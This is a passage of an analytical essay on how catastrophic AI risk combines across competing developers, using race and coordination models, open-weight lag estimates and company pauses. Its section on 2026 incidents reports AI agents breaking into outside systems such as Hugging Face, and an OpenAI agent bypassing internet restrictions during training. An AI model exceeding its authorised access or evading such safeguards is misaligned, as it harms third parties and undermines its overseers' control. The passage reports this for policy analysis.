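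The minimum is exactly right only if the risks overlap completely, so that C fails in every case where A or B would. This could happen if all three used the same kind of safeguard and C applied it less thoroughly.

| | World's chance of avoiding catastrophe | Gain if A removes its 1% risk | Gain if C halves its 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks overlap completely | 80% | None | 10 points |
| Risks are independent | 78.4% | 0.8 points | 9.8 points |

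C's care is worth the most in both rows, but with independent risks this is mainly because C has more risk to remove. One percentage point of extra safety raises the world's chance of staying safe by 0.98 points if it comes from C and 0.79 points if it comes from A, not a large difference. The product is the cube of the geometric mean, so it corresponds to ρ = 0 in Cornes and Hartley's formula, which makes safety a weaker-link good.

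The minimum also doesn't account for the number of developers. If 22 developers each had a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, the minimum would still be 99%. But if their risks were independent, the world's chance of avoiding one would be about 80%, the same as if C were the only developer.

Carelessness can also spread from one developer to another. The critique of OpenAI's policy notes that the 2025 version asks for an assessment of competitive dynamics, and argues that this makes OpenAI more tolerant of deploying dangerous capabilities. If competition with C lowered A and B from 99% to 90%, the world's chance would fall to 65%, well below C's own 80%.

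### Conitzer's games

How risks combine also affects whether a developer has reason to hold back. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyses the decision whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. After hearing people at a safety event in October 2026 disagree about whether this decision is a prisoners' dilemma, he modelled it as a two-player game in which each player either starts the process or abstains.

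Starting a process is worth 1 to the player who starts it and nothing to the other, and it causes expected damage r to each. If the risks add up, two processes cause each player expected damage of 2r. If such processes are either all disastrous or all harmless, the risks don't add up at all, and two processes cause the same expected damage as one. The table gives a player's result from starting, then its result from abstaining.

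| Game | If the other abstains | If the other starts |
|---|---|---|
| Risks add up, r = 1/4 | 3/4 or 0 | 1/2 or −1/4 |
| Risks add up, r = 3/4 | 1/4 or 0 | −1/2 or −3/4 |
| Risks add up, r = 3/2 | −1/2 or 0 | −2 or −3/2 |
| Risks don't add up, r = 3/2 | −1/2 or 0 | −1/2 or −3/2 |

When risks add up, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other does. At r = 1/4, both players start and both are better off. At r = 3/4, both still start, but each ends up with −1/2 instead of the 0 they would get if neither started, so this is a prisoners' dilemma. At r = 3/2, abstaining is better whatever the other does, so a player that understands the risk will hold back out of self-interest.

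When risks don't add up and r = 3/2, a player should abstain if the other abstains and start if the other starts, so there are two equilibria, as in the weakest-link game with three countries. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one neighbour's candles will burn down the whole house, so the other may as well light candles too. Neither would light any if the other didn't. Conitzer thinks people could end up in the bad equilibrium through habit, if they had always lit small candles safely and then only large ones were on sale. He suggests that AI developers may be in a similar position because they are used to pushing ahead with less ambitious systems.

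Conitzer expects the truth to lie between his two extremes. Suppose a fraction k of the second process's damage duplicates the first's. Once the other player has started, starting too brings a benefit of 1 and extra damage of (1 − k)r. This is worthwhile only if k is more than one third when r = 3/2, or more than 90% when r = 10. "They will do it anyway, so we might as well" is therefore a weak argument for a very dangerous project, unless a second project would add almost no danger.

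### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two rivals race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both rivals suffer damage D. When the winner takes everything, the expected results are:

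- **Deploying first:** πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Coming second:** −(1 − π)D

The damage term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe, deployment costs 8 and each rival would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Deploying first is better than coming second if the prize is worth more than 10, but the first developer can expect a gain only if it is worth more than 35. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region". With a prize of 20, for example, the first developer can expect to lose 12 and the second 20, although neither would lose anything if neither deployed. If the loss from a catastrophe rises to 1,000, the region widens to between 10 and 260. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a side that waits can expect to survive, so the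 prospect of greater destruction discourages a first strike.

Tan's result depends on assuming that if one developer waits, the other will deploy anyway. If the rival instead deploys only with probability q, waiting in the same example has an expected result of −20q, so deploying is better only if q is above 60%. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, q has to be above 96%. So a worse catastrophe deters deployment unless the rival is certain to go ahead. Tan cites a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their players are deciding whether to begin a race, whereas the rivals in the suicide region are already in one.

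Some developers seem to think their rivals will go ahead regardless. According to *An International Agreement*, Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen even without him. But agreements or inspections could change what developers believe about their rivals' plans.

The damage term also matters if the rivals differ in safety. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance. Going first would lower the chance of a catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth 10 if a catastrophe does 100 units of damage and 100 if it does 1,000. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and interprets public statements by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this thinking. If both rivals think they are the safer one, the people most worried about a catastrophe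 have the strongest reason to hurry. By the same formula, a developer that thinks its rival is safer has a reason to let the rival go first.

The prize drives the race in Tan's model. If the runner-up in the example were guaranteed about 42% of it, neither rival would want to go first until the prize was worth 60, which is also when deployment becomes worthwhile for the two of them together.

### How far behind are the others?

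Anyone with the hardware can run open-weight models, so these models give a rough idea of how soon a careless developer or user could have a dangerous system. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber capabilities. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The stronger of the two, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was four months behind on 70 short tasks and almost seven months behind in a simulated attack on a company network. AISI treats the simulated attack result as weaker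 evidence because it is based on fewer tests.

Other estimates don't agree on whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model about six months older. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's general index, the four-month gap would be nearly eight months.

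All these figures compare models with one another, so they don't measure how close any model is to being able to cause a global catastrophe. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, and a model that is good at breaking into computers may be much less useful for making a biological weapon. Still, the estimates suggest that a dangerous capability could spread from the leading developers to many other people within a year. The list of "relevant" companies and governments that an agreement has to cover would then grow quickly.

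A lag of a few months also matters less if the careless developer is one of the leaders. If only the most advanced system is dangerous, the risk depends only on how careful the leader is.

### The incidents of 2026

During 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached external computer systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. People also used agents to carry out attacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the firm Dream found open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

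These cases are good evidence that one developer's failure can harm people who never dealt with that developer. They are much weaker evidence for the weakest-link rule, because none caused a global catastrophe and the victims could respond.

The incidents make it harder to assume that the least careful developer is a small company far behind the leaders. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have more money and safety staff than almost any other developer. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and developers need stronger incentives to use them. A developer's care can also vary from one project to the next. If a company ran 1,000 experiments, each with an independent 99.99% chance of going safely, it would have only about a 90% chance of completing them all without an accident.

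Tan predicts that a limited disaster will not slow the race by itself, because it only raises people's estimate of D, which cancels out. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In August, Axios reported that some American developers had slowed releases over security risks, while Chinese developers pressed ahead and trained their open-weight models to be better at cyber tasks. But Z.ai, a Chinese developer, initially gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. Developers on both sides therefore made some sacrifice for safety, although delaying a release is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving the race.

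### Can one good apple save the bunch?

A careful developer that is also highly capable can protect others, for instance by finding and repairing weaknesses in software that everyone uses. The weakest-link argument leaves this out and counts only the harm that a careful developer avoids causing. Suppose A develops a defence that stops nine out of ten catastrophes, whoever would have caused them. In the example with three developers, C's risk falls from 20% to 2%, and the world's chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises from 78.4% to 97.8%. If A had only made its own systems perfectly safe, the chance would have risen to 79.2%.

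In an essay on how to solve the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between the most powerful system a developer has built and the most powerful one it could build safely. A developer stays safe by keeping what it has built below what it could build safely. Carlsmith acknowledges that one developer's caution doesn't make another cautious, but a developer that shares research and good practices can raise the level that others could reach safely. A careless developer may use the extra margin to move faster, so shared research is most useful to developers that already want to be safe but don't know how.

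Defence also has to reach people in time. If open-weight models match today's best closed models in four to seven months, defenders have about that long to find weaknesses and get repairs installed. A repair that is ready after three months protects a company that updates its software immediately, but not a hospital that takes a year. Publishing a repair can also help attackers. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that an open-weight model could turn published security repairs into working attacks before users had received the update.

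Hugging Face's experience supports both sides. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a criminal group can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face has specialists who can run such a model, so its success doesn't show that a hospital could do the same.

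A careful developer can also warn others. If it showed in a clear experiment that ordinary training methods produce systems that seek power, its rivals would have a selfish reason to change their methods, since they don't want to lose control of their systems either. But the evidence would have to convince people who stand to lose money or a strategic advantage by changing. If only a few hundred specialists could check it, everyone else would have to rely on a government institute or another body they trusted. Rivals might also suspect the warning was an attempt to slow them down.

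Defenders could more plausibly protect others from cyberattacks than from an engineered disease, and they would fail against an AI system much more capable than any they had. A careful developer can therefore protect the world from a careless one only by staying ahead or close behind, which gives even cautious developers a reason to keep up.

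## Does the leading developer's caution decide the risk for everyone?

When only the most capable AI system is dangerous, the risk to everyone is leader-determined, meaning it depends on how careful the leading developer is. The first nuclear test is an example. Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the team showed that this was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues stayed worried until after the test. It didn't matter how carefully German physicists would have checked the same calculation, because they had no bomb to test.

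Suppose developer A leads and has a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, while B would have a 70% chance if it led and C a 95% chance. The world's chance is 90% because A leads. Under the weakest-link rule it would be 70%, the lowest of the three figures, and under best-shot it would be 95%, the highest. If B overtakes A, the world's chance falls to 70%, even though no developer has become less careful. The weight of a contribution here depends on how capable the contributor is, rather than on the contribution's size, as in Hirshleifer's ranking.

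### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much care a leader will take when rivals are close behind. Each team has a randomly drawn capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

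A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins safely, to 1, where a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can still win by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which would give it a result of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore lets the leader win only if

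(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can afford safety of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, and no more.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, for example, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.5 without being overtaken. If it tried 0.7, the laggard would overtake it with safety just under 0.4, because a result of 0.4 is better than the 0.28 it would get by letting the leader win. The leader's extra caution would lower the world's chance of avoiding a disaster from 50% to 40%. If the two teams were equally capable, neither could choose any safety level above zero without being overtaken.

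In equilibrium the laggard takes even less care than the leader (0.2 in this example). Because the laggard never builds the AI, its carelessness does harm only indirectly, by limiting how careful the leader can be.

Under the formula, a longer lead or less enmity makes a race safer. Armstrong and his co-authors recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a promise by developers to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes, which makes losing the race less bad. Suppose the winner gives away half the prize, and the companies consider money going to those causes 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity is then multiplied by (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4), falling from 0.6 to 0.375, and the leader in the example can choose safety of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Bova and his co-authors suggest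 that the promise should bind only if every competitor signs, and acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break it.

### More teams, more information

The table shows the chance of disaster in four races, calculated with Armstrong's formulas. That chance depends on what the teams know about capabilities when they decide how safe to be.

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows everyone's |
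|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. If all capabilities are public, the average gap between the top two teams is one third of μ with two teams but one sixth with five, so the leader must give up more safety to stay ahead. More teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

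Information also makes the race more dangerous, which surprised the three authors. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability can't tell whether cutting corners will win it the race. A team that learns it is weak knows it has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners. When all capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival has to cut corners too. The level of enmity determines whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own, as the first and third rows show.

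The 2013 paper described complete ignorance as close to reality, because AI developers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. That is less true now that public tests rank the leading models every few weeks, so the risk-free result in the first column gives little reassurance.

### Luck, and a loser that matters

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. Write k₁ and k₂ for two states' scores, again capability minus safety. The first state wins with probability

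exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

where m measures how decisive the race is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if m = 1, 88% if m = 10, and almost always if m = 50. Armstrong's model is the limit as m grows.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. The race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as it went on. In 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the American government could forecast accurately how long the remaining work would take, and it began to put speed first.

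Luck also changes the effect of information. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they find that they are far apart, but cut corners to win if they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and his co-authors plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of private knowledge. Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress, and the United States, believing itself far behind, rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40, while the Soviet Union had four. The authors think the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by showing what it really had. But they chose such cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

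Their most useful change for the question of how safety combines is to let the loser's care count. A race may involve many risky tests, and the state that eventually loses carries out some of them. Safety is then

γ × (winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety)

At γ = 1, only the winner's safety counts. At γ = 0.5, safety is the average of the two contributions, which is the summation rule for a fixed number of contributors. As γ falls, both states take less care, because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. For states that know no capabilities and have an enmity of 0.9, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the safety each chooses to 55% of its former level, unless it was already at the maximum. Leader-determined risk therefore has one advantage over shared responsibility, because a developer that expects to win knows that its own care will matter.

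In this model, states are also more careful when the potential disaster is worse. In Tan's model, the size of the disaster cancels out because developers decide only whether to go first with a system whose safety is fixed. In this one, states choose how safe to make the system, and making it less safe can cause a disaster in a race they would have won anyway.

Whether a laggard is harmless depends on how hostile and capable it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model of risky technologies, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable doesn't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. A laggard that is both capable and very hostile may not wait, in which case the leader's caution doesn't decide the risk for everyone.

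### When firms race and when they hold back

These race models have each side choose its safety once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, instead let two firms change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is above it:

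D = max(A₁, A₂) − X

where A₁ and A₂ are the firms' capabilities and X is the threshold. If D is zero or less, there is no danger. Above zero there is a hazard, meaning the rate at which a catastrophe arrives per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. The hazard can rise with D but never falls. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

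Suppose both firms are at the threshold and the hazard above it is a constant λ. They can race, or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold. If both race, each gains (1 − g)α in profit growth from its own extra speed and loses (1 − g)β from its rival's. Each firm's net gain is therefore (1 − g)(α − β), which comes with a hazard of λ. But if the rival will race anyway, a firm that holds back gives up the full (1 − g)α, because it loses (1 − g)β either way.

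These two amounts divide the possible races into three regions. The middle column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. When the hazard rises with D, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an equivalent constant, the "effective hazard".

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
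| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

In the middle region, as in the weakest-link game, each firm will slow down if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9. Two level firms each get 0.4, measured against their current profits, if they both slow down, and about 0.345 if they both race. If a firm has a small lead and its rival always races, the leader gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, so it does slightly better to race.

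In the region with only racing, both firms earn more by racing, even allowing for the chance of losing everything, so they aren't trapped. But the model counts only their own lost profits as the cost of a catastrophe, so a hazard acceptable to the firms may be far too high for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took other people's losses into account.

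Faster progress on safety lowers both dividing lines. If g were 0.9 instead of 0.5, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm gives up little by waiting for a fast-moving threshold. Safety research therefore reduces what firms give up by holding back, as well as making AI safer, but it doesn't guarantee restraint. If the hazard rises in proportion to D, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the racing firms. The threshold also rises by itself in this model, so the model can't be used to explain who would pay for the research.

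Pacing also does not occur if capabilities start far above the threshold. Waiting for safety to catch up then takes too long, so the leader keeps racing even under the strategy meant to produce restraint.

### What a leader's pause buys

A leader can hold the frontier still by itself, but only until a rival catches up. Suppose firm A's capability is 10, firm B's is 7, and each can advance by one unit a month. If A pauses, the frontier stays at 10 for three months. Then B draws level, and either firm can move it. The frontier, which is the larger of the two capabilities, now stays at 10 only if both firms stop there, so safety depends on whichever firm restrains itself less. Measuring restraint instead of capability turns the maximum into a minimum, as measuring care instead of recklessness does.

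The pause also takes time to work, because existing systems stay dangerous until the threshold reaches them. If the frontier is two units above the threshold and safety advances by half a unit a month, the pause has to last four months. B would catch up after three months and would then have to pause too. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower races until it catches up, so the leader has to accept losing its lead before both can hold back.

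If all American developers paused, not just the leading one, and Chinese developers kept up their past pace, the frontier might not advance for about seven months. Epoch AI estimates that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Catching up could take longer if Chinese developers have relied on learning from American models, since they would have no new ones to learn from.

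A firm may also hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model so that a new system becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a delay, when the firm deploys it. In this version, a firm that breaks a pause has time to build a lead before its rival can respond.

In the same example, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.75 fall in the middle of the region where both outcomes are possible. Pacing is then worth 0.40 to a firm. Racing is worth 0.36 if its rival notices at once and races too, but 0.44 if the rival never notices. Firms can sustain pacing only if a rival would notice racing within about 0.27 units of time. At low hazards, pacing fails even if the rival would notice at once. At high hazards, firms can sustain pacing however long the rival would take to notice.

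Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from letting outsiders track their internal progress. Armstrong finds that information makes a race more dangerous, but the two models differ in how developers can use it. In Armstrong's model, teams choose only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by cutting more corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a broken pause by racing, so each firm has a reason to keep the pause if it knows that a violation will be detected. Publishing a ranking of capabilities could therefore be harmful in a race with no prospect of an agreement, but essential once developers have made one.

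### An experiment with people who fall behind

The race models predict that developers who fall behind take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 people who played technology companies in pairs online. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a large prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The probability of a setback rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

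Before the experiment, the researchers registered their predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction, and the researchers then looked for other patterns.

The clearest pattern was imitation. When a pair was level and a player had just chosen safe development, the odds that the player would switch to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe rather than safe. The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who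 had just chosen unsafe development, the estimated effect of a lead was slightly in the opposite direction.

The experiment is therefore suggestive evidence that falling behind makes people take risks, and somewhat better evidence that people copy a rival who takes risks. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when the winner's carelessness endangers everyone. They might be more careful, or they might take risks because they think a careless rival would harm them anyway.

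### Short leads

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of language models into one score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

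These leads are for individual models, and the next leading model can come from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 in March 2026, for example, and its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April. A company's lead may therefore last much longer than seven weeks.

A lead on the index may not be real. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 161.0, only 0.3 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, while the margin of error for each score spans more than ten points. The index also leaves out unreleased systems that companies use internally, which may be the most dangerous.

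If the leading developer determines the risk and companies take turns leading, the total risk over several years depends on how careful each of them is, in proportion to its time in the lead. Suppose the risk is 1% a year while a careful developer leads and 10% a year while a careless one does. If each leads half the time, the average is 5.5% a year.

Armstrong's formula predicts that developers this close together would take almost no safety precautions. In one respect, company policy has moved in that direction. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in a new version of its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which makes its caution explicitly dependent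 on Δ.

### The pauses of 2026

Yet some leading companies did pause that year. After finding that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted cyber evaluations involving outside systems and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

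In September, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then began a broader pause covering training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests.

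These pauses are evidence against the bleakest version of the race models, in which close rivals take no precautions. A company has its own reasons to stop a system it can't control, including legal liability and customers' trust, and the models leave most of these out. But the pauses are weak evidence that a leader will hold back for the world's sake. Each followed trouble with the company's own systems, and a two-week interruption lasts less than a third as long as the median stay at the top. OpenAI's open-ended pause in September was a larger sacrifice, because the company couldn't know how much of its position it would lose.

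Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 people signed an open letter urging the American government to support international work on tools for pacing development. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies from competition.

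The essay combined outside evaluation of developers with coordination across the industry and between countries. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to outside evaluation, and OpenAI promised to match that commitment. Starting with evaluation makes sense in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, where a company can safely reveal its progress before its rivals have agreed to anything but loses by slowing down first. Pacing in that region requires each company to expect the others to hold back, and public support from rival chief executives may strengthen that expectation. This support has no effect if the hazard that companies perceive is still in the region where racing benefits them all.

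## Do risks add up across developers, and is there a threshold?

Many dangers from AI don't depend on which developer leads. Every developer whose models help criminals adds to the number of crimes, and every risky training run adds another chance of an accident. Summation fits these cases because the harm or risk is the total of what each developer contributes. If only the most capable system is dangerous, however, developers further behind add nothing to the risk.

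Misuse adds up most clearly when the harms are separate. If criminals use developer A's models in 300 attacks and developer B's in 100, there are 400 attacks, and preventing one reduces the total by the same amount whichever developer does it. The developers' efforts no longer add up this way if criminals whom A turns away go to B, because prevention then depends on the most permissive developer. In both cases, developers may do too little to prevent misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

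Developers' independent risks of causing a single catastrophe add up if we measure them as cumulative hazard rather than as probabilities. In the earlier example, developers A and B each had a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophe and C had an 80% chance, which multiply to 78.4%. We can write each chance as e^(−H), where H is the developer's cumulative hazard. H is about 0.010 for A and for B, and 0.223 for C. The total is 0.243, and e^(−0.243) is again 78.4%. Contributions measured as reductions in hazard therefore follow the summation rule, so removing 0.01 of hazard helps equally whichever developer does it.

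Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, treat developers' risks as independent in their base case and consider an alternative in which only the leader's risk matters. If two developers have a 90% and an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster, and either could cause one, the world has a 72% chance of avoiding disaster. If only the winner of the race could cause one, and each developer is equally likely to win, that chance is 85%.

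### Gan's model of a shared hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast competing developers advance when their hazards add up. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, a fixed share of its choosing for capability research, and the rest to serve customers.

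If developers spend 50% on capability research, the takeoff takes 18 months. Cutting that share to 25% lengthens the takeoff only to 22.1 months, partly because computing power doubles every six months, so a slower developer does its later research with more chips.

The hazard has two sources. A model of a given capability is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and training a more capable one adds danger with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been.

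A month of delay therefore gives developers more safety knowledge by the time they reach each level, but it also exposes the world to each level for longer. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard the "value of a month", V. If V is 1%, another month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01. V is 8.3% at 50% research and lower at slower speeds, where safety research has already removed most of the hazard.

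A developer's expected payoff is

U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

where H is now the total cumulative hazard from all developers, T is the number of months until the developer finishes, and r is its monthly discount rate. B is what the company is worth without the prize for commercial leadership, Π is the value of that prize, and p is the chance of winning it. A catastrophe caused by anyone wipes out the whole payoff. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how strongly the market rewards being early. Gan sets κ at 0.075, which means that a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

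### Three hurdles for a month of delay

If one of N equal developers arrives slightly earlier than the rest, the total hazard rises by V/N for each month it saves, because each developer produces one Nth of the hazard. The early developer gains r from being paid sooner, and its chance of winning rises by κ(N − 1)/N² per month. Multiplying this increase by the prize Π and dividing by the developer's expected stake, Π/N + B, gives a proportional gain of κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB).

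A developer has no reason to change speed when its cost equals its gain:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the hurdle, the minimum value another month of delay must have for a developer to accept it. Gan uses three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize share of one half, which gives a hurdle of 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month.

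If speed didn't affect who won the prize, κ would be zero and the hurdle would be Nr, or 0.75%, because each developer would still ignore the danger to the other two. A common rule that sets the same research share for everyone accounts for the full hazard and gives nobody a head start, so its hurdle is r, or 0.25%.

| | Hurdle, per month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
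|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the best research share would be 7.7% and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%. Most of the benefit in Gan's main result therefore depends on developers accepting a delay of several years.

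The share of the danger attributed to the prize depends on the order in which Gan removes the two causes. In the table, the prize is removed first, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each developer first has to count the full hazard from its own research, while still competing for the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%. Removing the prize after that closes only 39% of the original gap. The two causes reinforce each other, because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will take three times as much risk for the same gain.

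### What one developer can achieve

Suppose one of the three developers cuts its research to 0.06% by itself. Its rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

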